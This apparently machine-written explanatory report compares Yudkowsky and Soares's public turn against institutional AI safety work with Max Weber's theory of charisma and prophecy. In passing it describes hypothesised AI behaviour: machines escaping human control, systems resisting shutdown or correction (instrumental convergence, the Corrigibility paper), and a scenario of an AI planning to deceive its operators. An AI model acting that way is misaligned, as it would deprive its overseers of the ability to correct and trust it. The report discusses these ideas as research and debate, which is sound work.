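# AI risk founders against institutional safety work since 2022, and Max Weber's theory of charisma

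## Who are the founders, and what had AI safety become by 2022?

AI safety is research and policy work that aims to prevent accidents, misuse and other serious harm from artificial intelligence. Part of the field deals with the danger that machines far more capable than people could escape human control and kill everyone. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American researcher and writer, began working on this problem in the early 2000s at a small non-profit he had co-founded, now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Nate Soares, a software engineer, joined him there in 2014 and is now its president. For years hardly any scientists took the idea seriously. By 2022 several hundred people worked on the problem for a living, some of them at the companies that build the most advanced AI.

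From 2022 Yudkowsky and Soares said publicly that this field was failing, and from 2023 they called for a worldwide halt to the development of more capable AI. On the surface, their quarrel with the field's institutions resembles a pattern the German sociologist Max Weber (1864–1920) described, in which someone with a personal mission challenges the officials who now look after an earlier message. Whether the resemblance holds is a question about authority, and answering it would not settle whether the warnings are true.

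### Superintelligence, alignment and p(doom)

Superintelligence means AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly every mental task. *The Problem*, by MIRI staff (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025), uses a stricter definition, requiring that the system substantially surpass humans "in all capacities, including economic, scientific, and military ones". It expects AI to move quickly from human level to far beyond it, and cites the board game Go, in which programs went within about a year from never having won a match against the weakest human professionals to never losing one against the strongest. Go has fixed rules and a clear winner, so the example is better evidence that AI can surpass human ability than of how quickly a general system would do so.

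Alignment is the work of making an AI system reliably pursue what its makers or users intend. Burden and colleagues (2023) define it more broadly in *From Turing’s Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, where an aligned system behaves according to the values of a particular entity, which may be a person, an institution or humanity as a whole. The choice of entity matters because a system could act on one government's values and still be disastrous for everyone else.

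DT Next's *DoomsdAI*, a reprint of Kevin Roose's September 2025 New York Times profile, sets out Yudkowsky's main reasons for thinking alignment very hard. The first is "orthogonality", the claim that intelligence and benevolence are separate traits, so that a system does not become kinder as it becomes smarter. The second is "instrumental convergence", the claim that almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources and with nobody able to switch the machine off, so a powerful system might act against people even if its goal had nothing to do with them. In the standard illustration, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom made popular, a machine told to make as many paper clips as possible destroys humanity for the raw materials. Yudkowsky also feared an "intelligence explosion", an idea that goes back to the British mathematician I. J. Good, in which an AI that can design better AI produces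 a better designer, which improves the design again. People may then have little time to notice that they gave the first version the wrong goal.

Each step has its critics. The computer scientist Yann LeCun argues that a superintelligent machine would have no built-in drive to preserve itself. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, in their standard textbook on AI, note that there are mathematical limits on how efficiently any program can solve some problems, and that these limits might rule out an intelligence explosion.

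The slang term p(doom) means a person's stated probability that AI will cause human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. There is no agreed method for estimating it. Yudkowsky told Roose at their first meeting that the chance of AI killing him was 99.5%; Roose puts his own figure at 5 to 10% and calls it "vibes-based". Bensinger and colleagues quote Geoffrey Hinton, one of the most cited scientists in the field, as giving a 10% chance of extinction within 20 years and, on another occasion, a risk of more than 50%. Only the first estimate has a time limit, which may explain part of the gap. Yudkowsky has since told Roose that people should "stop making up these numbers".

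### Yudkowsky, Soares and their institute

Yudkowsky, born in Chicago in 1979, grew up in an Orthodox Jewish family and left school after eighth grade because of chronic illness. He taught himself computer science and became involved online with a group of futurists called the Extropians. He then wanted to build a machine as capable as the human brain. Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who met the teenage Yudkowsky, told Roose in the DT Next profile that Yudkowsky seemed to think he was the only person on the planet smart enough to do it.

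In 2000 Yudkowsky and the internet entrepreneurs Brian and Sabine Atkins founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. (The "singularity" is the hypothetical moment when machines overtake human intelligence.) By MIRI's own account, the institute aimed to speed up progress towards smarter-than-human AI, nearly the opposite of what it wants now. Yudkowsky had assumed that greater intelligence would bring greater morality. After looking into it, he decided he had been completely wrong, and around 2003 the institute turned to what he then called the problem of "Friendly AI".

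The institute stayed small, and in 2011 it worked out of four apartments in downtown Berkeley. Yudkowsky found his audience mostly by writing. He wrote first on *Overcoming Bias*, a blog he shared with the economist Robin Hanson, then on LessWrong, a forum about human reasoning that he founded in February 2009. In 2010 he began a Harry Potter fan novel of more than 600,000 words, meant to teach its readers to think clearly. Many of his readers came to call themselves rationalists, and AI risk was one of their main subjects. *Singularity Summit* (2010), a blog post from the charity evaluator GiveWell, shows how narrow the circle was. Its writer knew about the issue only from three sources, all connected to Yudkowsky or his institute: LessWrong, *Overcoming Bias* and conversations with Michael Vassar, the institute's president at the time.

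Luke Muehlhauser ran the institute from 2011 to 2015 and made it more conventional. Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* credits his tenure with a more professional organisation, better relations with AI researchers and the change of name to MIRI in 2013. The institute also cut back on public outreach in favour of mathematical research, which drew in Soares.

Soares, born in 1989, earned a degree in computer science and economics at George Washington University and worked at Microsoft and Google. In a letter reproduced in *Upcoming AMA with new MIRI Executive Director Nate Soares* (2015), he recalls attending his first MIRI workshop in December 2013, while still at Google, and getting a job offer soon after. He wrote a dozen papers in a little over a year, half of them as main author. In *MIRI’s New Executive Director*, Krakovna (2015) announced in May that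 Soares would succeed Muehlhauser, who was leaving for a research post at GiveWell. Soares led MIRI until 2023 and then became its president.

The paper *Corrigibility* (2015), which Soares wrote with Yudkowsky and two colleagues, is typical of MIRI's research in those years. It is about how to design an agent that lets its makers correct it or shut it down, even though nearly any goal would give it a reason to resist. The four researchers worked with idealised mathematical agents and did not train an AI system. Soares and Yudkowsky say this paper introduced the phrase "AI alignment problem". Soares has admitted that a later programme, which began in 2017 and involved more engineering, had largely failed by the end of 2020.

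### How the worry became an occupation

By that time other people were doing most of the work. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) had brought the argument to many readers. In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a new non-profit, held a conference in Puerto Rico. Stephen Hawking, Elon Musk and dozens of AI experts signed an open letter that came out of it, calling for research into making AI safe and beneficial. The research priorities attached to the letter cited MIRI's technical agenda, and Soares wrote happily that the subject had "finally hit the mainstream". He named expanding MIRI's research team as one of his top priorities.

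Most of the growth came elsewhere. *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers*, a 2022 post on the forum of the effective altruism movement (people who try to work out how to do the most good), put the field at about 300 full-time technical researchers and 100 others working on policy and strategy. The table gives its figures for some of the main groups and the year each began.

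| Organisation | Type | Founded | Technical safety researchers, 2022 (95% range) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI | Non-profit | 2000 | 10 (5–20) |
| Future of Humanity Institute, Oxford | University institute | 2005 | 10 (5–30) |
| DeepMind | Company | 2010 | 20 (5–60) |
| OpenAI | Company | 2015 | 20 (5–50) |
| Center for Human-Compatible AI, Berkeley | University centre | 2016 | 25 (5–50) |
| Anthropic | Company | 2021 | 15 (5–40) |
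| Redwood Research | Non-profit | 2021 | 12 (10–20) |

These numbers are rough estimates based on staff pages, LinkedIn and conversations, and the post's author had little confidence in the one for Anthropic. If they are right, the three companies' safety teams made up about a fifth of all technical researchers, and MIRI under 4%. The largest category, around 80 people, consisted of independent researchers, students and people on training programmes who belonged to none of the listed organisations. Several more groups, including the Center for AI Safety and Conjecture, had opened only that year.

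Publication grew even faster than staff. A reply beneath the same post cites an analysis that counted fewer than 20 new alignment papers and forum posts in 2017 and more than 400 in 2022. Forum posts had grown much faster than papers, so much of this literature had not appeared in academic journals. But by then a student could write a doctorate on the subject in university groups such as Sam Bowman's at New York University and Jacob Steinhardt's at Berkeley.

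Newcomers in 2022 also had a clear route into the field. The career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours recommended the work and tried to count the people doing it. SERI MATS, a mentoring programme, took about 30 fellows that summer. Grants paid for much of this and for MIRI as well. By July 2022, according to EA Forum's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, MIRI had received over $14.7 million from Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker that also funded other safety groups. Yudkowsky and Soares drew salaries in the same small, grant-funded field they would soon criticise.

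The work inside the companies differed from MIRI's. In 2017 Paul Christiano of OpenAI and colleagues there and at DeepMind published a technique now known as reinforcement learning from human feedback. People say which of two short samples of a system's behaviour they prefer. A second program learns to predict those preferences, and the system then learns to behave in ways the program predicts people will prefer. People had to judge less than 1% of what the system did. OpenAI later applied the method to language models, where it helped turn a text predictor into a chatbot that people wanted to use. The method counted as alignment research and also improved the product, which is one source of the later disagreement over what safety teams are for.

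AI safety gained two more layers after 2022. From 2023, the leading companies published safety frameworks, written policies that tie their precautions to the measured abilities of their models. The British and American governments also each set up an AI safety institute in 2023. The British one, now called the AI Security Institute, grew from dozens to hundreds of staff in about two years, according to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *CAIF Appoints First CEO*.

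### What the founders had to do with the companies

Yudkowsky and Soares neither ran nor owned any of the three companies, so they could not hire or dismiss a safety team or hold back a model. They had a different kind of influence, which Yudkowsky had held from the beginning.

In 2010 Yudkowsky introduced the founders of DeepMind to the investor Peter Thiel, who had helped pay for the Singularity Institute's conferences. Thiel became DeepMind's first major investor, and Google bought the company in 2014. According to Roose's profile in DT Next, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has credited Yudkowsky with a critical part in the founding of OpenAI and suggested a Nobel Peace Prize for him. Altman was complimenting a man who would like to see OpenAI closed, and his remark is not evidence of what the company's other founders had in mind. Anthropic's connection was through the wider AI safety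 community. When a group of researchers left OpenAI in 2021 to start Anthropic, well-known figures in AI safety encouraged engineers to apply, and wealthy allies put in money.

People also moved between these places. Christiano wrote a paper on game theory with Yudkowsky and others in 2014, later led OpenAI's work on aligning language models, and left in 2021 to found the Alignment Research Center. Victoria Krakovna, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute who had announced Soares's appointment in 2015, became a research scientist at DeepMind. MIRI's *Our Team* lists her as an adviser, along with Stuart Russell, who directs the Berkeley centre in the table above.

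Roose writes that he still routinely meets employees of top AI companies who tell him, a little sheepishly, that Yudkowsky's Harry Potter novel inspired their choice of career. This is a reporter's impression and doesn't show how many employees feel this way, but it suggests that some of the staff Yudkowsky now criticises took the job partly because of him.

### Who counts as a founder

Roose describes AI safety as a field that Yudkowsky "more or less invented". The biography on MIRI's *Eliezer Yudkowsky* page more modestly calls him "a founding researcher" of AI alignment. MIRI claims to have been the first organisation to advocate for and work on the alignment of superintelligence as a technical problem. MIRI has an interest in making this claim, but the claim is narrow and the dates support it, since the Oxford institute opened five years after MIRI and two years after MIRI turned to alignment.

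The worry is much older. LessWrong's *History of AI risk thought* begins with Samuel Butler, who suggested in 1863 that machines might replace humans as the dominant beings on Earth, and goes on to the science fiction of the 1920s and 1930s. Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of AI safety* names Good, the computer scientist and novelist Vernor Vinge and the engineer Bill Joy among those who commented on the subject between 1950 and 2000. While running Yudkowsky's institute, Muehlhauser (2012) traced the main arguments up to 1993 in *AI Risk & Opportunity* and found that they had not appeared all at once in the minds of a few people. One reader commented, half joking, under a companion post, *AI Risk and Opportunity*, that the history had reduced their "hero worship of Eliezer" by 20 to 40%.

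From here on, "the founders" means Yudkowsky and Soares. The term covers Yudkowsky because he started the institute and wrote much of what drew people to the subject, and Soares because he led it for eight years and has made the public case jointly with Yudkowsky. Bostrom and Russell also have good claims to the title, as do Brian and Sabine Atkins in the literal sense. Soares's claim is weaker, since he was about eleven when the institute opened and joined it fourteen years later. This report refers to other early figures by name.

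## What did Weber mean by charisma, routinization and the prophet?

Max Weber's idea of charisma is part of his theory of authority, a word he used more narrowly than most people do. In *The Theory of Social and Economic Organization*, Weber (1922) defined it as the probability that a given group of people will obey commands from a given source. Obeying means acting on a command because it is a command, whatever one thinks of its content. Someone who wins people over by skill in discussion has influence rather than authority. Weber conceded that the boundary blurs in practice and that even a salon can come close to authority.

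People obey for many reasons, including habit, self-interest and affection, but Weber thought no system of rule relied on these alone. Rulers also encourage the belief that they have a right to command, which he called legitimacy. He sorted authority into three types by the grounds for that belief.

Legal authority rests on rules. People obey an official only within the limits of the office. The official holds the post because of technical training, works under a superior and owns neither the post nor its equipment. Traditional authority rests on custom. People obey a king or a patriarch personally, but custom also limits what he may demand. Charismatic authority rests on devotion to one person's holiness, heroism or exemplary character, and to whatever that person reveals or commands.

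Weber called these "ideal types", meaning descriptions he had deliberately sharpened, and he did not expect to find a pure case in history. This makes them useful for comparing mixed cases, but it also means that somebody determined to find charisma can find a little of it almost anywhere.

### What makes a leader charismatic

"Charisma" means "gift of grace" and comes from early Christian vocabulary. Weber took the idea from Rudolf Sohm, a German law professor. It came out of a dispute over whether the church as an institution had ruined or saved its founders' work. In 1892, Sohm argued that the first Christians gathered freely around people with God-given gifts, and that the Catholic Church violated that original spirit by building itself on law (Adair-Toteff 2016, *Max Weber's Sociology of Religion*). The church historian Adolf Harnack answered that the church had survived only because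 it developed a hierarchy and fixed doctrines.

Weber dropped the theological meaning of charisma and defined a charismatic leader as anyone whom followers treat as having "supernatural, superhuman, or at least specifically exceptional powers or qualities". His examples include war heroes, shamans, Napoleon and the socialist journalist Kurt Eisner, who led the revolution in Bavaria in 1918. He also named Joseph Smith, the founder of Mormonism, though he allowed that Smith might have been a swindler. The definition doesn't depend on whether these people deserved their following, so calling someone charismatic in this sense neither praises nor criticizes them.

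Charisma lasts only as long as followers recognise it, but Weber wrote that no prophet has ever thought his gift depended on what the masses made of him. A charismatic leader regards people who hold back as failing in a duty. In *Max Weber's Theory of Charisma and Its Applicability to Anthropological Research*, the anthropologist Burkhard Schnepel calls this an ambivalence between freedom and duty. Followers are free to withhold recognition, but the leader claims they are not. If followers come to regard their own consent as the source of the leader's right to lead, charismatic authority begins to turn into democratic election.

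The leader also needs proof of charisma, originally a miracle, though victories or other successes can serve. A leader who goes without success for long is likely to lose authority, especially if followers do not benefit. Weber pointed to the emperors of China, who had to do public penance after a defeat, drought or flood and might even have to abdicate.

This rule is hard to apply to someone who prophesies disaster. If the disaster comes, the prophet was right, but the followers suffer with everyone else. If people listen and prevent it, nothing happens that could prove the prophet right. Followers then have to judge the prophet by something else, such as smaller predictions that have already come true.

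Weber also saw charisma as opposed to regular economic life. Charismatic leaders despise the steady pursuit of a regular income, so a salary scale is incompatible with charisma in his scheme. They may still seek wealth. Warriors want plunder, and party leaders need money for their campaigns. Weber counted gifts as a proper means of support, "sometimes on a grand scale involving foundations", along with begging and even bribes, so large donations are compatible with charisma.

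A charismatic leader calls disciples because they seem to have gifts of their own. Nobody appoints, promotes or dismisses them, and they have no careers or fixed duties. There is no body of rules, so the leader judges each case afresh. If two people claim charisma and contradict each other, no procedure can settle the matter. They can only fight it out, by magic or by force, and in principle one of them must be in the wrong.

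Weber thought charisma was the greatest revolutionary force in periods ruled by tradition, though he called reason equally revolutionary. Reason works from outside, by changing people's circumstances or teaching them to see their problems differently, while charisma can change people from within, through suffering, conflict or enthusiasm. Readers who check the reasoning of a public argument and agree with it have therefore not submitted to charisma, even if the author is a remarkable person.

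### How charisma becomes routine

Weber argued in *The Theory of Social and Economic Organization* that charisma in its pure form exists "only in the process of originating" and cannot last. Either the group falls apart or its authority becomes more ordinary, based on rules, custom or both. He called this change *Veralltäglichung*, literally "making everyday", which English translators translate as routinization.

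Routinization starts with the followers, who believe in the cause and want their community to last. The leader's staff want this even more, because they have more to lose. They would like families, a secure place in society and a reliable income. A few enthusiasts will give their whole lives to a calling, but most people will eventually "make their living" from it. Weber thought a movement would disintegrate without this, and he did not call it corruption.

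These interests become obvious when the leader dies or disappears and the group needs a successor. Weber listed six solutions. Followers can search for a new leader who shows the right signs, as Tibetan Buddhists do for a new Dalai Lama. They can leave the choice to an oracle or to lots. The old leader can name an heir, or the closest disciples can do so. Charisma can pass down a family. A ritual can also transfer it from one holder to the next, as when a bishop ordains a priest by the laying on of hands. Most of these methods shift people's trust from the leader's own qualities to a procedure, a bloodline or a ceremony.

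Ritual transfer can produce what Weber called the charisma of office, in which people believe in the powers of a position rather than those of the person who holds it. His example is the power to forgive mortal sins. Christians at first credited it only to martyrs and ascetics who had shown exceptional holiness, but it later became a power of every bishop or priest. Swatos, in *Routinization*, explains that the office makes its holder's acts sacred whatever the holder's moral character. A church can then survive bad priests, but it also invites the complaint that an unworthy man is selling something he does not possess. The Quakers called a preacher who relied on his office a "hireling", and Weber traced such conflicts from the Donatists and Montanists of the early church to the Puritan revolution.

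Weber thought changes in the staff were more fundamental to routinization than succession. The group introduces training and entrance tests, though in his view charisma can only be "awakened" and "tested", never taught. A successor chosen by the staff, unlike a genuine charismatic leader, cannot overrule these tests. Staff members also acquire positions with incomes attached. In a religious movement, they become the clergy and everyone else the laity. Gifts and plunder no longer cover the costs, so the organisation needs dues, taxes or some other dependable revenue. Much of this can happen while the founder is still alive.

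As Schnepel points out, Weber wrote that his three types of authority cannot form a single evolutionary line, so Swatos goes too far in adding that, for Weber, all legitimate authority has its roots in charisma. An organisation can have rules, salaries and trained staff without any prophet in its past. Anyone who calls an institution routinized charisma therefore has to show that it grew out of a charismatic following, and the presence of officials is not enough to show this.

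### Prophets and priests

The prophet is the clearest case of personal charisma in Weber's work. Commentators have applied the word to people in AI, but Weber (1922), in *The Sociology of Religion*, defined it precisely as a "purely individual bearer of charisma" who proclaims a religious doctrine or a divine command because of a personal mission. A priest offers salvation by virtue of an office. Even priests who have charisma of their own get their right to act from their place in the hierarchy. Weber observed that almost no prophets had come from the priesthood.

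In Weber's account, prophets seize their mission rather than receive it from any human organization. They also work without pay, or at least without regular fees, which Weber used to distinguish them from priests and professional diviners. Early Christian communities, for example, limited how long a travelling prophet could enjoy his friends' hospitality, and Buddhist monks could accept only alms they had not asked for. Weber considered the prophet's work closer to that of a popular orator or political pamphleteer than to a teacher's, because prophecy depends on emotional preaching, spoken or written.

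He separated two kinds of prophet. An ethical prophet, such as Muhammad, demands obedience in a god's name. An exemplary prophet, such as the Buddha, shows others a path by following it himself and appeals to their own wish for salvation. (Adair-Toteff gives Muhammad as exemplary and the Buddha as ethical, but Weber had them the other way round.)

Weber defined prophets narrowly. He excluded philosophers and social reformers, however much they resembled prophets, because they did not proclaim a religious truth received by revelation. He also excluded Luther, Calvin and Wesley because they claimed neither a substantially new revelation nor a special command from God. Someone with a purely secular message therefore cannot be a prophet, but can still be charismatic, as Eisner was.

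Yet Weber did not sharply separate the founder of a religion from the "renewer" who preaches an older revelation, and wrote that the two types merge into one another. This seems to conflict with his exclusion of Luther, who thought he was returning to an older message. The best way to reconcile the two passages is to ask what gives the preacher the right to speak. A prophet may preach an old message if a personal call gives him the right to preach it, whereas a reformer like Luther appeals to a text that others can read for themselves. Weber also allowed that the older revelation a renewer preaches might be imaginary.

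### The unpaid prophets of ancient Israel

Weber's fullest study of prophets is *Ancient Judaism*. According to Schluchter's *The Approach of Max Weber's Sociology of Religion* (2004), it began to appear as a series of journal articles in October 1917. Weber never revised it for the collected edition he was planning. Adair-Toteff shows that the three figures who mattered most to Weber were Amos, from a family of shepherds; Isaiah, a nobleman; and Jeremiah, from a family of priests.

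Amos, Isaiah and Jeremiah all announced disaster. Amos told the rich that their treatment of the poor would bring catastrophe on the whole people. Isaiah warned of the Assyrian empire and of the alliance with Egypt meant to keep the Assyrians away. The prophets said that God had forced them to speak, and both Amos and Jeremiah resisted at first. Most of the time nobody listened. Weber wrote that such men seemed to outsiders at the time to be "above all, political demagogues" (quoted in the Biblical Archaeology Society's *The Prophets as Revolutionaries*). He also counted the Athenian statesman Pericles as a demagogue, so he did not intend the word as an insult. Sell (2023) likewise finds that Weber defined Israel's prophets by their political role in relations between states.

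Weber contrasted these men with the royal priests, official seers and professional prophets of their day, and pay was central to the contrast. A prophet who was supported by a king had a reason to promise him victory, while one who took no money and foretold ruin could expect only ridicule or worse. Amos rejected the title *nabi*, which would have put him among the professionals.

The contrast usually holds, but it has exceptions. Nathan was a court prophet, yet he confronted King David for taking another man's wife and arranging the husband's death, as *The Third Sword* (2023) recounts. Jeremiah came from a priestly family, and many scholars consider him the purest of the prophets. A paid position is a reason to examine someone's claims more closely, but it does not show whether the person is honest.

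These prophets were also renewers, who accused the people of breaking an old agreement with God. Weber thought they attacked injustice mainly because it violated the law of Moses and explained God's anger. They had no programme of social reform, and they usually did not want the priests' or the king's position for themselves. *The Third Sword* describes them as trying to veto abuses by both.

### Did Weber have a theory of renewal?

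Weber called the conflict between personal charisma and the charisma of office or birth "a typical process in many historical situations". He added that revolutions under charismatic leaders against powers based on office or birth occur in organisations of every kind, "from states to trade unions". So he did not confine the pattern to religion or the distant past.

Schnepel argues that Weber saw charismatic breakthroughs as recurrent episodes that can happen under any historical conditions, rather than as the start of a one-way road to bureaucracy. Each breakthrough interrupts the advance of rational organisation for a while, and then routine returns. But Weber did not expect breakthroughs to come at regular intervals, and Schnepel notes his belief that rational discipline makes it harder and harder for charismatic individuals to have an effect.

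Weber had much less to say about when charismatic movements arise. The American sociologist Talcott Parsons, who edited the English translation of *The Theory of Social and Economic Organization*, noted this gap in his introduction. Parsons suggested that people feel insecure when established routines and expectations break down, and that attaching themselves to a charismatic movement can relieve the insecurity. This is plausible for the Nazi and Communist movements he had in mind. It is less clear that it explains a dispute inside a church order or a profession, where most people's daily lives go on as before.

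Weber also never said that a charismatic rebel must appeal to the institution's own origins. He discussed revolts against office in his theory of authority, and the renewer of an old message in his sociology of religion. The history of the manuscripts may explain why he did not connect the two. Schluchter dates the chapter on religion to about 1913 and says that Weber never revised it. Weber returned to the theory of authority in 1919 and 1920 and cut it from about 200 pages to about 50. He died in 1920 with both projects unfinished.

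Weber therefore left only parts of a theory of renewal. He described a recurring kind of conflict and its two sides, and explained why routine usually wins in the end. He gave no way to predict when such a conflict will begin or whether the challenger will change anything before it ends. Applying "Weber's pattern" to a new case means combining passages that he kept separate.

Weber insisted that sociologists should not pass value judgements, but Schnepel finds his concept of charisma loaded with them. Weber feared that bureaucracy would crush individual freedom, and he thought a charismatic individual might halt it for a time. Adair-Toteff argues that Weber admired the prophet Amos as an example for the political leaders Germany needed after the First World War. Calling one side of a dispute prophets and the other side officials therefore hints that readers should admire the prophets. Weber's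 account of routinization helps correct this bias, because he thought a charismatic movement would not last long without officials.

### Francis of Assisi and David Berg

The early Franciscans are an example of renewal in practice. In 1209 Francis of Assisi asked Pope Innocent III to approve a rule of life for a handful of companions, which was little more than a few passages from the Gospels. The rule grew along with the following. A long version of 1221 failed to win papal approval, partly because it lacked proper legal form. A version in more legal language was approved in 1223, with the help of Cardinal Ugolino, the order's protector in Rome. The small charismatic community was becoming an organisation with ministers, local superiors and a constitution.

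By the autumn of 1226 Francis was dying and no longer governed the order. He dictated a Testament that looked back to the order's beginnings. He said that nobody had shown him what to do until God revealed to him that he should live according to the Gospel. The first friars had worked with their hands and begged when their work did not bring in enough. He told the friars that the Testament was a reminder and an exhortation, not a new rule. But he ordered them to read it alongside the rule at all their chapters, the formal meetings of the order, and forbade anyone to add interpretations.

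This put the friars in a difficult position, because the man whose example they had joined to follow had given them instructions while holding no office. In 1230 Ugolino, by then Pope Gregory IX, ruled that they were bound by the rule of 1223 but not by the Testament. He reasoned that Francis could not impose such an obligation without the consent of the friars, especially the ministers, and that he could not bind his successor because an equal has no power over an equal. Gregory was treating Francis as a former office-holder, whereas some friars wanted to obey the Testament because it came from Francis.

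The two sides overlapped. In the same Testament where he spoke from personal revelation, Francis also defended office charisma by telling the friars to obey the head of the order and to honour every priest, even a sinful one, because of the priest's office. Giovanni Parenti, a former judge who headed the order from 1227 to 1232, took the duty of poverty literally, so not every official was trying to relax it. The quarrel outlived everyone involved, and groups of friars later broke away over changes to the rule on poverty. Pope Boniface VIII declared them heretical in 1296.

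David Berg, an American preacher, had far more direct power over his officials. He founded the Children of God in California in 1968 and later led it from seclusion, mostly by letter, while a hierarchy of leaders grew up between him and the ordinary members. In 1978 he dismissed most of those leaders and dissolved their hierarchy. The sociologist Roy Wallis, who studied the movement over several years, used the case to argue that routinization is not automatic. A living leader may see that officials, fixed rules and predictable duties threaten his own authority, and may break them up before they become too strong. (The movement became notorious for the sexual abuse of children, and the comparison extends only to how Berg held on to power.)

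Although Berg could remove people from their posts and Francis in 1226 could only make requests, both were addressing organisations they had founded and once led. Weber's remark about revolts "from states to trade unions" also covers charismatic rebels who did not found the institution they attack. But the less the rebel or an earlier prophet shaped the institution, the more the conflict looks like ordinary opposition rather than renewal.

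### Seven tests

The seven tests below combine what Weber wrote about charisma with what he wrote about conflict between a person and an office. He did not compile such a list himself. Four of the tests (recognition, personal insight, distance from paid office and proof) are signs of charisma in general. The other three (the link to an earlier following, the return to an earlier message and the later routinization) are signs of renewal in particular, so a person can be charismatic without renewing anything.

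Recognition and personal insight matter most, because charismatic authority can't exist without them. Proof and renewed routinization take time, so it may be too early to judge them in a recent case. The table also lists what would count against a fit, because real cases are always mixed and almost anyone with admirers and a grievance would otherwise qualify.

| Test | Counts for a fit | Counts against it |
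|---|---|---|
| Recognition by followers | People accept the person's demands as a duty because they trust the person | People find the arguments convincing, or admire the person and do as they please |
| An institution descended from the original charisma | Its staff, rules or offices grew out of an earlier charismatic following | It grew mainly from other sources, such as business, government or ordinary science |
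| A claim from personal insight over office or credentials | The person's own call or special understanding is the reason to listen | The person relies on a post, a qualification or reasoning that anyone can check |
| Distance from paid office | The person lives on gifts or other irregular support and holds no post in the institution under attack | The person draws a regular salary or has a career in an established organisation |
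| Return to an earlier message | The person accuses the institution of abandoning what it first stood for | The demand is new, or the person's own message has changed |
| Proof or success | Followers look for signs that the person is right, and lose faith if the signs stop | Support rises and falls for unrelated reasons |
| Renewed routinization afterwards | The new following acquires staff, rules, regular income and a way of replacing its leader | The following breaks up, or never becomes an organisation |

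## Why did the founders turn to open pessimism in 2021 and 2022?

Yudkowsky and Soares were pessimistic about AI long before they made a point of saying so. In 2014 Soares reportedly gave a 5% chance that people would build sufficient safeguards into advanced AI. The Puerto Rico conference of 2015 made him more hopeful, and for a while he put humanity's chances above 10%. He lowered them again as the political situation worsened and as he came to think less of some of the people he had met there. Between the end of 2020 and mid-2022, he and Yudkowsky gave up on their own main line of research and began telling the rest of the field how bad they thought things were.

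### The research that failed

Through a programme MIRI began in 2017, Soares and Yudkowsky hoped to find an alternative to the usual way of building powerful AI, one that would make alignment easier. Most modern systems are neural networks, which developers train by gradient descent. A program measures how far the network's output is from a target, adjusts the network's internal numbers slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this an enormous number of times. The finished network may work very well even though nobody can tell from the numbers how it does so. Soares and Yudkowsky kept most of their work on an alternative private.

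In MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020), Soares wrote that the project had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main work. He did not know whether they had carried it out badly, the problem was too hard or the underlying theory was wrong. Part of the trouble was that they were moving too slowly, since they thought the field had to solve alignment before somebody built dangerous AI. Some of the staff left, and others tried to rescue parts of the work. The project did not fail for lack of money, since Open Philanthropy alone had given MIRI $4.38 million that year.

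After their own research programme failed, MIRI's research leaders remained "quite pessimistic" about most of the alignment proposals they had seen. But MIRI had designed its programme to avoid ordinary neural networks, so its failure is weak evidence about proposals for making those networks safe.

### The conversations of 2021

The founders began explaining themselves openly because they now had fewer better uses for their time. In November 2021, MIRI (2021) published a chat from early September in which Yudkowsky took questions from invited guests, most of them anonymous. He called the situation "incredibly grim" and said he saw no way out through hard work alone. Asked about the growth of the safety community, he said most researchers chose projects they knew would succeed and produce a paper, which ruled out real research from the start. He made an exception for a few people, including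 Christiano, who he said was at least trying to have foundational ideas, although they were "all wrong".

Another guest asked whether public fear might slow AI down. Yudkowsky was doubtful. He thought fear might delay it by anywhere from three months to two years, with a great loss of goodwill, and that officials might respond by deciding their own government had to build the technology first. He regarded the problem as mainly technical, because he could not imagine the world coordinating well enough to stop. Eighteen months later he was calling for a worldwide halt, which was a new demand.

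MIRI followed the chat with a series of longer debates. *Late 2021 MIRI Conversations* lists participants including Rohin Shah of DeepMind, Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy, Christiano, and Richard Ngo, who later joined OpenAI. MIRI deliberately left the transcripts almost unedited. In *Alignment Newsletter* (2022), Shah summarised Yudkowsky's case as a claim that people will keep improving AI until it destroys the world or somebody uses it to prevent that. The debates also covered how suddenly AI would become powerful and why its good behaviour might not keep up with its growing ability. The last of them, *Shah and Yudkowsky on alignment failures* (2022), appeared in March 2022, and neither side had persuaded the other.

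### "Death with Dignity"

On 1 April 2022 Yudkowsky published a post on LessWrong titled "MIRI announces new 'Death With Dignity' strategy". He wrote that humanity was not going to solve alignment, "or even try very hard", and that survival was out of reach. To show why, he imagined researchers at DeepMind seeing signs that a new system might be planning to deceive its operators. In his scenario, nobody there knows how to build a system that won't do this, and the managers carry on because the signs are uncertain and competitors are close behind. Even if DeepMind and Anthropic both held back, he wrote, Facebook's AI laboratory would destroy the world perhaps a year later.

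Yudkowsky thought people who believed this would be tempted either to give up or to pin their hopes on some convenient assumption. *MIRI's Death with Dignity but in 80 seconds* describes the goal he offered them as raising the log odds that humanity survives, a quantity he called dignity, rather than aiming for survival itself, which may look hopeless.

The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. A 1% chance of survival means odds of 1 to 99. A 2% chance means odds of 2 to 98, or 1 to 49, which is slightly more than double. A 50% chance means odds of 1 to 1, and doubling those to 2 to 1 gives a chance of about 67%. Each doubling of the odds adds one to their base-2 logarithm, and Yudkowsky counted this as one "bit" of dignity. Going from 1% to 2% therefore earns almost the same dignity as going from 50% to 67%.

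This makes progress visible when the chances are tiny. Doubling a 0.1% chance gives 0.2%, and both round to zero, hence Yudkowsky's joke about raising our chances "from 0% to 0%". But ten doublings of the odds would turn 0.1% into slightly more than 50%. Yudkowsky agreed that enough dignity could in principle save everyone, but he told readers not to count on it because he expected more bad news to cancel out the gains.

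The same gain in log odds can also change the probability of survival by very different amounts. Doubling the odds raises a 1% chance that everyone lives to about 2%, but raises a 50% chance to about 67%. Yudkowsky took this into account in deciding how hard to work. He wrote that he had worked hardest when survival seemed closer to 50%, had partly burned himself out, and was now trying a little less hard.

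Much of the post was about how to behave. Yudkowsky told readers not to lie about the odds to keep people's spirits up, and not to adopt clever schemes on the grounds that everyone would die otherwise. He said he would not do anything extreme and unethical himself, because such acts would not save the world. He added that he had previously tried not to panic people, and that this had worked no better than the other things he had tried.

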